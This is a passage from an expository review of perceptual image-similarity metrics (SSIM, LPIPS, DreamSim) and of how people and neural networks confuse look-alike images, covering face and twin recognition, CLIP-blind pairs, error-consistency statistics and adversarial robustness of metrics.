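SSIM still compares windows at matching positions, so movement lowers the score sharply. The rotated horse scores only 0.36 against its original. SSIM can also be high for pictures of different things. Sharif and colleagues compare a portrait with two altered versions. The version with another person's face swapped in scores 0.95, while the version with added noise, which clearly still shows the original person, scores 0.87.

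### Distances between network activations

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, replaces the pixels with the activations inside an image classifier. Its inventors, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define the distance between images x and x₀ as:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕ𝓌 − ŷˡ₀ₕ𝓌)‖²

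LPIPS passes both images through the same network. At each layer l, the network produces a list of activations for every position (h, 𝓌) on a grid of height Hₗ and width Wₗ. LPIPS rescales each list to unit length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, and multiplies the differences by a set of weights wₗ. It then squares and sums the results, averages over positions, and adds up the layers. Only the weights are fitted to human judgments. There are 1,472 of them when the network is VGG, a classifier often used for this purpose.

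The judgments come from the BAPPS dataset. Zhang and colleagues took photographic patches of 64 by 64 pixels, distorted each in two ways (for instance by blurring it or shifting its colours), and asked people which version was closer to the original. People spent about three seconds on each choice. The researchers kept the patches small so that viewers would be less likely to think about what they depict. The dataset also includes the outputs of real image-processing programs and has about 484,000 judgments in all.

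Averaged over six test sets, pixel distance matched people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Three classifiers that had not been fitted to human judgments matched 67.0% to 68.9%. Networks trained without labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as the classifiers, but networks with random weights did much worse. So training on photographs, even without category names, brings networks closer to human judgments of distortion.

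The human score on the same test was 73.9%, which is lower than the noise ceiling described earlier. The human score is the probability that two viewers agree, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a proportion p choose one of the two patches. If 80% of viewers choose the same patch, the human score is 68% and the noise ceiling is 80%. A metric could therefore beat the human score without being better than people at judging similarity.

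Choices of this kind also leave viewers free to decide what "closer" means. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, a question with no correct answer. They therefore ran a second test with correct answers, in which people saw two patches for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Viewers called 28% of the distorted pairs the same. Metrics that did well on one test generally did well on the other (correlation 0.93).

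LPIPS is less useful for measuring similarity in larger structure because it compares activations position by position, and its weights were learned from image patches too small to show most objects whole. Its scores often don't match people's judgments when two pictures differ in an object's pose, the camera's viewpoint or the number of items shown.

### Whole-image embeddings

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, built a metric for such cases. DreamSim joins the embeddings from three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into one list of numbers f(x). CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO learned from pictures alone. The distance between two images depends on the angle between their lists:

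D(x, y) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(y))

Two images have a distance of zero if their lists point in the same direction. Unlike LPIPS, the formula doesn't compare the images position by position, so moving an object may not change the distance much.

The human judgments come from another dataset, NIGHTS. Fu and colleagues used an image generator to produce 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. Participants chose which of two pictures was more like the third. The researchers discarded a set as soon as anybody disagreed, and kept those with at least six unanimous votes. About 20,000 sets remained, with an average of seven votes each.

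They then adjusted the three networks with a training loss of max(0, 0.05 − Δd) for each set, where Δd is how much farther the rejected picture is from the reference than the chosen one. The loss is zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05. The adjustment involved only about 0.67% of the networks' parameters. Afterwards, the metric matched people's choices on 96.2% of the sets held out for testing, compared with about 90% for unadjusted DINO.

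That figure applies only to comparisons on which people agree. If 80% of people would choose the same picture, seven random viewers are unanimous only about 21% of the time, so the filtering removed most of the hard cases. All three pictures in a set come from the same category, so NIGHTS has no sets that test whether a muffin looks more like a dog than like another muffin. DreamSim might still judge such cases sensibly, but its score on NIGHTS isn't evidence that it does. Its developers also found that it depends more on the foreground than on the background, so it may rate two pictures of similar objects in different places as more alike than a viewer interested in the whole scene would.

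### Looking alike and meaning alike

In a third large collection of judgments, people compare 1,854 different kinds of objects, such as aardvarks and ambulances, using one photograph of each. They see three photographs at a time and pick the odd one out. Fu and colleagues list 4.7 million such judgments, one per set of three.

Researchers fitted 49 dimensions to 1.46 million of these choices. Each object has a score on every dimension, and many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as being an animal or being round. If xᵢ is the list of scores for object i, the probability that viewers keep i and j together and reject k is:

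P(i, j | k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Averaging this over every possible third object k gives the similarity of i and j. The averaging matters because people's choices depend on the third object. A viewer who sees a chihuahua, a muffin and a cat will probably reject the muffin, but if a lorry replaced the cat, the viewer might well reject the lorry.

Neural networks can now supply the 49 scores for new photographs without new human judgments. The combined predictions of eight networks correlate at up to 0.90 with similarity scores that people gave independently for varied sets of objects. For sets that contain a single kind of thing, such as animals or furniture, the correlation is at most 0.54. The method therefore predicts which kinds of objects people group together well, but is poor at finer differences within a kind. A high similarity score may reflect what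 two objects are for, or where people find them, as much as how they look.

Ordinary photographs make appearance and meaning hard to separate, because things of the same kind usually share colours and shapes. Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat*, searched the object photographs for sets of three in which the two come apart. They took activations from an early layer of VGG as a measure of low-level similarity and activations from its last layer as a measure of high-level similarity. For each layer they computed:

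D = corr(F(root), F(image 1)) − corr(F(root), F(image 2))

F stands for the layer's activations and "root" for the reference picture. A positive D means that image 1 is more similar to the root than image 2 is. In the chosen sets, the low-level and high-level values of D correlated at only 0.13.

Seventeen people then saw each reference picture for two seconds and had three-quarters of a second to choose which of two others was more like it. High-level similarity had a strong effect on their choices, and low-level similarity had a weaker but clear effect of its own. People chose the high-level match less often when the other picture was the low-level match. So visual resemblance can lead a hurried viewer to choose a picture of a different kind of thing.

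However, the size of the low-level effect depends on the network used to measure similarity. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues repeated the analysis with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual areas, its early layer did not predict people's choices. They had picked the pictures using VGG, which gave VGG an advantage. It is safer to say that people respond to something VGG's early layers also detect than that anyone has measured low-level similarity in general.

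Brain data give a similar mixture. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* (Chong, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's similarity ratings for 4,950 pairs of pictures with patterns of activity in the visual brain. The researchers used a model to predict this activity instead of measuring it for these pictures. The ratings correlated modestly with similarity in both later visual areas, which respond to things like faces and places (0.36 on average), and early areas (0.28).

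### How well the metrics track people

A metric that does well on the dataset it was tuned for may do badly on another. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this on attacks that have no limit on pixel distance. Three attacks recolour a photograph, and three alter it with an image generator. The 346 participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers compared each altered image's average rating with its scores on 15 metrics that compare it with the original, including SSIM and LPIPS but not DreamSim. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the metric ranked the images in the same order as people did and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The number of ratings per image is estimated from the totals.

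| Attack | Average rating | Ratings per image | Best metric | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 9 | TOPIQ, 0.46 | SSIM, 0.07 |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 3 | PieAPP, 0.17 | VIF, −0.09 |
| NCF (colour) | −1.69 | 2 | PSNR, 0.15 | WaDIQaM, 0.03 |
| DiffAttack (generator) | −1.39 | 2 | TOPIQ, 0.27 | CW-SSIM, 0.01 |
| AdvPP (generator) | −0.52 | 10 | TOPIQ, 0.10 | CW-SSIM, −0.16 |
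| ACA (generator) | −1.16 | 2 | TOPIQ, 0.14 | CW-SSIM, 0.04 |

None of the 15 metrics followed people's ratings across all six attacks. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, correlated best with the ratings for four attacks, but its correlation was slightly negative for cAdv. PSNR, which is just the L2 distance on a logarithmic scale, did best for NCF.

Two features of the experiment may make the metrics look worse than they are. First, an average of two ratings is very noisy, and no metric can predict noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best correlation was still only 0.10. Second, the metrics compared each altered image with its original, while people judged whether an image looked modified without the original beside it. A wall repainted in a plausible colour may look real even though it differs greatly from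 the original. The results are therefore strong evidence against using these metrics to decide whether an alteration looks natural, but weaker evidence about how well they measure similarity.

The way a network learns also affects how closely it agrees with people. A discriminative network learns which label goes with an image, and a generative one learns which images are likely to occur at all. Earlier comparisons usually pitted networks against each other that also differed in design, size or training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept those the same and varied only the balance. Their networks assign a probability to each combination of image x and label y, which splits into two parts:

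log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part rewards correct labelling, and the second rewards a good model of the images. A setting α controls the mixture, from 0 (purely discriminative training) to 1 (purely generative). On BAPPS, the network with α = 0.6 scored highest at choosing the closer patch. It scored 57.5% on the same-or-different test, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

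Chang Ortega and colleagues report that agreement with people was highest at an intermediate value of α on all six of their tests. The best value ranged from about 0.3 for using the parts of a picture that people find informative to about 0.8 for matching how divided people are over ambiguous images. The intermediate peak is less convincing in the test of whether networks classify by shape or by texture. The preference for shape kept rising with α, and the researchers considered the purely generative network's score unreliable because that network had never learned to classify. The experiment makes it unlikely that a single network will be the best stand-in for every kind of human similarity judgment.

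### Metrics can be fooled too

A metric made from a neural network has a gradient, which an attacker can use to fool it, as with any other network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that when a viewer judges one of two pictures to be closer to a reference, an imperceptible perturbation can often reverse the metric's choice without changing the viewer's. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), metrics built on a neural network inherit its sensitivity to such perturbations along with its useful features.

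Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied an adversarial perturbation of at most 4/255 to the reference picture in each NIGHTS set. A standard CLIP network's agreement with people fell from 85.1% of the sets to none, and DINO's fell from 90.2% to 1.1%. DreamSim combines networks of these types, and Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, showed that combining them does not remove the weakness. DreamSim can therefore fail when it compares a reference picture with a copy that has been invisibly perturbed.

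Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP adversarially, so that its embedding of a perturbed image would stay close to the original network's embedding of the clean one. The new metric agreed with people on 91.1% of NIGHTS sets without an attack and 71.8% with one. Defences usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but this one increased it, for example from 69.1% to 74.1% on BAPPS, even though the retraining used no human similarity judgments. Under attack on BAPPS, however, the robust metric was right only 20.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an attacker could still reverse most of its answers.

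In another experiment, they started with a plain grey image and changed it step by step until its embedding was as close as possible to that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise with standard CLIP, but with the robust version it was a recognisable picture with the right content. Standard CLIP can therefore score a photograph and a patch of noise as very similar, which is the same kind of error that a fooling image causes in a classifier.

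Ghazanfari and colleagues took a stricter approach and built a metric with a mathematical guarantee. Their network is "1-Lipschitz", meaning that its output never moves farther than its input does, measured in L2. Suppose that picture A is closer to the reference than picture B by a margin m. A perturbation of the reference with an L2 norm of δ can change each distance by at most δ, so it cannot reverse their order as long as δ is less than m/2. Croce and colleagues point out that the guarantee considerably reduces the metric's agreement with people. The guarantee also depends on the L2 norm, and Sharif and colleagues had shown that a change within an L2 limit can alter what people see, in which case a metric that keeps its answer is wrong.

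### What would make a similarity score independent evidence

A similarity score can depend on what a researcher wants to test, even though the same two files always produce the same number. This problem takes a different form for each kind of metric.

Elsayed and colleagues altered images of cats until networks labelled them dogs. If CLIP places an altered cat closer to photographs of dogs, the perturbation may have added dog-like features that people could also use. Or it may have caused the same error in CLIP as in the other networks, which would be another example of transfer.

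A metric fitted to human judgments also cannot show that those judgments are right. Suppose that people confuse muffins with chihuahuas, and a metric trained on human choices puts them close together. Because the metric was built to reproduce what people choose, it would give the same result if the choices came from a quirk of human vision. It can still be useful for predicting people's choices, provided that it was trained on judgments from different people about different pictures.

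A model can appear to predict people's similarity ratings better than it does. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected ratings from 0 to 10 for every pair of photographs within each of six sets of 120. VGG's features explained 19% of the variation in the furniture ratings. Fitting a weight for each feature to the ratings raised this to 67%, slightly above the reliability of the ratings themselves (65%). In a stricter cross-validation control, the figure was 35%, which removed about two-thirds of the improvement. For animals, it fell from 84% to 74%.

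One way to avoid both problems is to use a measure that has learned from neither photographs nor people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes such a measure, based on how well each pixel can be predicted from a small group of its neighbours. It needs no training data, so it cannot have picked up a flaw from ImageNet, and it performs competitively with learned metrics on BAPPS. But it describes fine local structure, so it is better suited to judging distortions of one picture than to explaining why a muffin resembles a dog's face.

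For most confusions, an independent check needs a similarity measure that was not used to produce the images and that shares as little as possible with the network under test, including its training photographs. The measure should already have predicted people's errors on similar comparisons. Neither BAPPS nor NIGHTS can establish this for pictures of different kinds of things. Because almost any change to a picture will shift its score, researchers also need a control change of the same size, such as the upside-down perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used. Measured brain responses could be a further check, if no neural network was used to predict them.

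Even a score that passes all this shows only that two images are close by some measure, not that people confuse them for that reason. To find out, researchers would have to change the feature they suspect. If the dark spots make a muffin look like a chihuahua, people should mistake it for a dog less often when the blueberries are removed, and removing an equally large but irrelevant detail should make little difference.

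## Ordinary photographs that people mix up

Unaltered photographs are useful for studying confusion because they show what was really in front of the camera, so anyone who calls a muffin a dog is wrong. The possible explanations are features that muffins and dogs share and flaws in how the viewer processes images. A likeness that misleads both people and networks is probably in the pictures, while one that misleads only people or only networks may depend on how they process images. The table gives examples of all four combinations, including photographs that mislead neither.

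| | A network places the two close together | A network separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| People tend to confuse them | Pigs and warthogs; identical twins at a strict security cutoff | Identical twins, if the network only ranks pairs by similarity; perhaps chihuahuas and muffins at a glance |
| People rarely confuse them | Two dogs facing opposite ways | Front views of two unrelated people |

Twins appear twice because a network's similarity score becomes a confusion only when someone sets a cutoff for "same person".

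### Chihuahuas, muffins and other look-alike objects

Collages of chihuahuas and muffins spread across the internet in 2016 and became an informal test for image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition*, Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin (2018) retrained VGG-19, a network already trained on ImageNet, to tell the two apart. They report an accuracy of nearly 98%, but they used all 1,000 pictures they had collected, 500 of each, so it is unclear whether the test pictures were new to the network.

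The researchers also list the labels that five companies' recognition services gave to six of the pictures. None of these labels identifies a dog as food or a muffin as a dog, although many are vague, such as "dog" or "bread". The comparison makes the services look more accurate than they were, because the researchers often had to search the top five or ten labels for a suitable one.

For the general-purpose models that came later, which answer questions about pictures, a collage also tests whether the model can keep track of which picture is where. *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (2024) tested this with many kinds of pictures, using only those that all eight models could handle one at a time. When the pictures appeared together as panels of a larger image, GPT-4o, one of the best of the eight, performed about 20% worse on average. The layout must have caused most of that loss, so an error on a collage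 does not show that a model confuses the things in it.

Neither study measured how often people mistake a muffin for a chihuahua, so the pair's place in the table is provisional. The 2018 results suggest that networks could already tell the two apart.

More recent models still have trouble with other look-alikes. For *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 258 everyday photographs and had a model name one object in each, along with a similar-looking object that was absent. One photograph, for example, showed a newspaper but no magazine. They asked ten models about both objects. Averaged over all runs, including some in which the models reasoned at length before answering, the models were right 97% of the time about the object that was present and 78% of the time about the absent one.

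Errors in the answer key explain little of this, because when the researchers checked a sample by hand, the look-alike object was absent in 113 of 114 cases. But a model chose the pairs, and nobody measured how often people would confuse them. None of the ten models was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would do.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the likeness. Asked whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the picture, models should have answered that there was no magazine. They rejected such questions only 44% of the time when the absent object resembled something in the photograph, compared with 73% when it did not. Among models that reasoned before answering, over two-thirds of these errors involved photographs in which the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. One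 model concluded that there was no licence plate in the picture and then gave the plate's position. Such errors come from accepting the question's premise, not from failing to see the difference. Wang and colleagues cite 1975 experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in which people, too, were more likely to report later that they had seen an absent object if a question had presupposed it.

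Toys, statues and drawings are a different kind of look-alike, since a viewer can recognise an alligator in a statue and still know that it isn't a real alligator. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), a collection of about 700 look-alikes and 500 pictures of the real thing in 16 categories. The paper uses RoLA to test CLIP, which places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, by checking whether each picture's embedding is closer to that of a caption such as "A photo of a real dog" or one such as "An image of an object that looks like a dog". The best pair of captions gave the right answer 81% of the time, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike".

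They then tried to find a direction in the embedding space that leads from real things to look-alikes:

1. For each category, average the embeddings of the real examples and, separately, those of the look-alikes.
2. Subtract the first average from the second.
3. Average these differences over 15 categories, leaving out the one to be tested.
4. In the remaining category, classify a picture as a look-alike if its embedding points far enough along the resulting direction.

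This method was right 88% of the time without any caption, and about 95% of the time when combined with one. These figures are probably slightly too high because they come from the best of several settings. But a direction learned from other categories could still separate real alligators from alligator statues, so CLIP's embeddings must contain much of the information needed to do this. Two pictures can therefore have similar embeddings even if those embeddings encode the difference between them.

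The new direction also improved image search. When Cohen and colleagues searched a large collection for "a photo of a real" animal or object, human raters judged 66% of the top five results to be real examples. Shifting the query along that direction, away from look-alikes, raised this to 83%.

Cohen and colleagues assume that people find the distinction easy, and they did not measure how often people get it wrong. However, their raters labeled each search result as real, a look-alike or something else, and they disagreed mainly about closely related animals, such as a warthog from a search for pigs and a serval, a spotted African wild cat, from a search for cats. In these cases CLIP and some of the raters probably responded to the same features, such as the shape of a snout. But some raters may have seen the animal clearly and not known its name, or may have reasonably counted a serval as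 a cat.

People may be worse at telling look-alikes from the real thing when they only glance at them. Cohen and colleagues cite brain recordings made while people looked at objects that happened to resemble faces. The brain at first responded to these objects as if they were faces, and took about 250 milliseconds to distinguish them from real ones.

### Faces and identical twins

Face comparison gives better evidence than muffins, because researchers have measured people's errors on the same pairs of photographs they gave to neural networks. The average person makes mistakes on 20% to 30% of trials when judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023).

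These studies usually measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a general tendency to answer "same person" does not affect it.

Identical twins are the hardest case. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023) showed 87 students 120 pairs of faces, cropped to hide most of the hair. A third of the pairs showed one person twice, a third showed identical twins, and a third showed unrelated people of the same sex and race and similar age. One photograph in each pair was a front view. The table gives the students' average AUC for telling same-person pairs from each kind of different-person pair.

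| Second photograph | Unrelated people | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Front view | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Turned by 45° | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Turned by 90° | 0.87 | 0.65 |

A network trained on 5.7 million photographs of about 58,000 people scored 1.0 at telling unrelated people apart and 0.96 at telling twins apart. It matched or beat every student in all but one condition. So identical twins have visible differences even in tightly cropped photographs, and most people miss many of them.

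More time helps people find these differences. In an earlier study that Parde and colleagues describe, people told twins apart correctly 79% of the time after two seconds and 93% of the time when they could look for longer. They also did better when the faces had markings such as moles or scars. With unrelated faces, they did as well in two seconds as with unlimited time. So people who confuse twins after a quick look have often missed visible details.

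The network's success can be reconciled with a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which no algorithm could detect a twin posing as the other. NIST set each algorithm's cutoff so that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would pass as the same person. Suppose that a network gives scores of about 0.8 to two photographs of the same person, 0.6 to twins and 0.1 to unrelated people. It ranks nearly all same-person pairs above nearly all twins, so its AUC is close to 1. But a security system with a cutoff of 0.4, which keeps out almost everyone else, would accept one twin as the other even though the network's scores reflect the difference between them.

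Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people and networks find the same faces alike, so Parde and colleagues compared the students' average rating of each pair with the network's similarity score. They made separate comparisons for the three kinds of pair at each of the three viewing angles. Six of the nine comparisons showed a reliable correlation, between 0.38 and 0.63. People and the network were therefore often responding to some of the same features, though a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

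Towler and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion. They gave 20 difficult pairs from a test for forensic laboratories to 177 people and 10 face-recognition networks. The people included forensic examiners and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good with faces but have no special training. The networks' average AUC was 0.88, about the same as that of both expert groups, while untrained participants averaged 0.76. For pairs that showed the same person, the similarity ratings of people and networks correlated only weakly (0.27 on average), but those of the two expert groups correlated no more strongly (0.25). For pairs of different people, the correlation between people and networks was −0.19. Read literally, this means that the networks tended to give lower similarity ratings to the pairs that people rated as more alike. The expert groups still agreed with each other on these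 pairs, with a correlation of 0.37.

The negative figure is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from only seven pairs of faces. Two unrelated rankings of seven items often have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Averaging over 177 people and 10 networks doesn't remove this uncertainty, since they all judged the same seven pairs. Parde and colleagues used 40 pairs of each kind and found some positive correlations for pairs showing different people, so the supposed reversal is probably not a general rule. Their method also favours higher correlations, because averaging many people's ratings removes much of the individual noise.

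Towler and colleagues found better evidence of a difference between experts and networks when they combined answers. Averaging the ratings of experts and networks was almost always more accurate than averaging the ratings of experts alone, but combining networks with one another helped little. Averaging works best when the members of a group make different mistakes, so the networks probably shared many errors with one another and fewer with people.

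Resemblance between strangers is common by a network's measure. Parde and colleagues describe a study in which researchers took a network's average similarity score for identical twins and looked for unrelated people who scored at least as high. They found at least one such match for 6,153 of 15,455 people, or 40%. The researchers did not ask people about these matches, so the figure reflects how crowded the network's embedding space is rather than how many people have a convincing double.

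Genetic data can help check a resemblance without relying on human or machine vision. In *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (*Cell Reports*, 2022), Joshi, Rigau and colleagues report that people whose faces the algorithms matched had similar genotypes but differed in DNA methylation (chemical marks that affect how genes work) and in the microbes living in their bodies. The genetic similarity is evidence that the algorithms detected a real physical likeness instead of a quirk of the photographs. It does not show which facial features the algorithms used, and shared ancestry could produce both similar genes and similar faces.

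### Pairs that a network finds alike and people can tell apart

Researchers can look for the reverse case among pictures on which two networks disagree. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) compares CLIP with DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without captions. The researchers searched ImageNet and a second large collection for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they called CLIP-blind pairs. They examined the pairs by hand and wrote questions about details that CLIP seemed to have missed, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?". The final test has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

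People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered the questions about both pictures correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People would score about 92% by that standard if their errors were independent. Of the models tested in 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

LLaVA, an early open model that uses CLIP to process pictures, scored only 5.5%, much worse than guessing. A model can score this low without being wrong about most of the individual pictures. If the dog faces left in one picture and right in the other, a model that answers "left" both times is right about one picture but gets no credit for the pair. A model that cannot tell the two pictures apart is therefore likely to score near zero.

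The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and written text. Larger networks and more training data improved CLIP on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA's successor and another model that relied on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. When the researchers fed LLaVA features from both CLIP and DINOv2, its score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The models probably missed details because CLIP's features did not represent them in a usable form.

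How the researchers chose the pairs limits what the test can show about CLIP. They selected pictures that CLIP placed close together and DINOv2 placed far apart, so adding DINOv2 was almost bound to help. A search in the opposite direction might well find pairs that DINOv2 fails to tell apart. The two cutoffs are also not directly comparable, because each network has its own typical range of similarities.

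It is also unclear whether people would say the pictures in a pair look different. Two photographs of similar dogs facing opposite ways look alike in most respects. The participants' high score shows that they could see a detail when asked about it, not that they would have noticed it unprompted or rated the pictures as dissimilar. In some cases, CLIP's high similarity score may be a reasonable summary that leaves out the detail in question.

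Researchers still use a version of the test for CLIP-style models, in which the models match pictures to short descriptions. It has 135 pairs, 15 for each kind of detail. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) used it to evaluate a new training method, and notes that a single pair changes a category's score by 6.67 percentage points. The 2023 scores for general-purpose models are too old to show how current ones would do. Results from a different test, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), suggest that newer models have improved but still miss things. Across its three broad groups of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84% and GPT-5.5 between 56% and 85%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%.

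### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Individual pairs show that people and networks can be misled together or separately, but not how often each happens. For that, researchers use error consistency, which measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the proportion of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that proportion would be if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p and q, it equals pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose that a person and a network each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly, as follows:

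| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree in being right or wrong on 80% of the photographs. Unrelated errors would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If the errors were unrelated, both observers would fail on only 4 photographs instead of 10. A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same images. Because κ corrects for accuracy, it would be −0.11 if both observers were right 90% of the time and agreed on 80% of the images. Their errors would overlap less than chance predicts.

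A hundred photographs give only a rough estimate. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.25, so the true value could lie between about 0.13 and 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses this problem, which earlier comparisons of people and networks largely ignored.

High accuracy also limits κ. Suppose the person still gets 80% right but the network gets 99% right. Even if the network's single error falls on a photograph the person also got wrong, κ is only about 0.08. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network's κ with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ for a nearly perfect network is therefore not evidence that it sees differently from people.

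A high κ is also ambiguous, because κ ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. A person and a network may both misidentify a dog in a dark photograph, one calling it a bear and the other a chair, and κ counts this as agreement. A second measure, misclassification agreement, is how often both chose the same wrong label among the images they both got wrong, also corrected for chance. A high score on this measure is better evidence than a high κ that both responded to the same misleading features.

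People rarely misname clear photographs of common objects, so researchers usually blur the images, lower their contrast or add noise. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and networks on distorted images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that such values mean little unless people are also compared with each other. Levels of different distortions are also hard to compare, because nobody can say how much blur equals a given amount of noise.

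Xu and colleagues used people's own performance as the common scale. They reanalysed an existing set of photographs in 16 categories, with 14 types of distortion and four participants for each level of distortion. They converted each accuracy a to its log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), and computed:

Δ = (mean log odds for distorted images − mean log odds for clear images) / standard deviation for clear images

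For clear images, the mean log odds were 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone to 70% correct would give log odds of 0.85 and a Δ of about −4.6, whether it was blur or noise. The scores fell into four groups, from distortions with almost no effect to those that made images unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues left out the unrecognisable images when they compared people with models, because guesses are not evidence of shared features.

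They tested 31 models of three types. Convolutional networks, such as VGG, build up a description of a picture from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers can directly relate distant parts of a picture. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learned from pictures with text. Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. Under strong distortion, vision transformers did about as well as vision-language models, and convolutional networks fell behind. With strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people was close to zero.

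The ranking therefore depends on how hard the images are, and a single average over all distortions would hide this. Accuracy also did not reliably predict how well a model's errors matched people's. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, but their errors matched people's less well under mild distortion.

People's errors were more like other people's errors than like those of almost any model. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same photographs and often chose the same wrong label. In these shared mistakes, which Xu and colleagues call "false leads", the distortion hides what the object is and makes it look like something else in particular. Several models made many of the same mistakes, and shared visual features best explain the errors on those images. Under stronger distortion, people still agreed somewhat about which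 images were hard, but agreed less often about what the images seemed to show.

This study supports limited conclusions about people and machines in general, because it had only four participants per condition and tested mostly well-known older models, not current general-purpose systems. Newer models may come closer to people on some tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how models group the parts of an image, based on the principles by which people see separate elements as belonging together. Agreement between two people averaged κ = 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. The highest model scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. This does not make those models more human than people, because they were compared with the average of ten participants, which is less noisy than any one person. The most typical participant scored 0.616 against the same group.

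Part of the remaining gap may come from fine detail. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that networks behave more like people when this detail is removed from pictures, as one would expect if networks relied on small patterns that people barely use. But filtering can also change a network's accuracy, and the maximum possible κ is higher when that accuracy is close to people's. The researchers therefore calculated the maximum κ at each level of accuracy to judge each network against that limit.

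## Whether small perturbations made for networks also sway people

A muffin resembles a chihuahua by chance, whereas a perturbation is calculated without any person taking part. Two papers by overlapping teams at Google report that perturbations made for networks also push people towards the label the attacker chose. If so, people and networks presumably respond to some of the same things in the image. The effect is reliable but far weaker in people than in networks, and the main disagreement is about what such a weak effect means.

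### Altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They left out photographs whose overall colour or brightness revealed the class, such as those of pets on large green lawns, nearly all of which showed dogs.

To compute each perturbation, the researchers combined ten convolutional networks by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the networks gave to the target class. If nine networks give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is only 0.46. The attack therefore gains most by raising the lowest probabilities. The researchers kept an altered cat or dog image only if all ten networks misclassified it.

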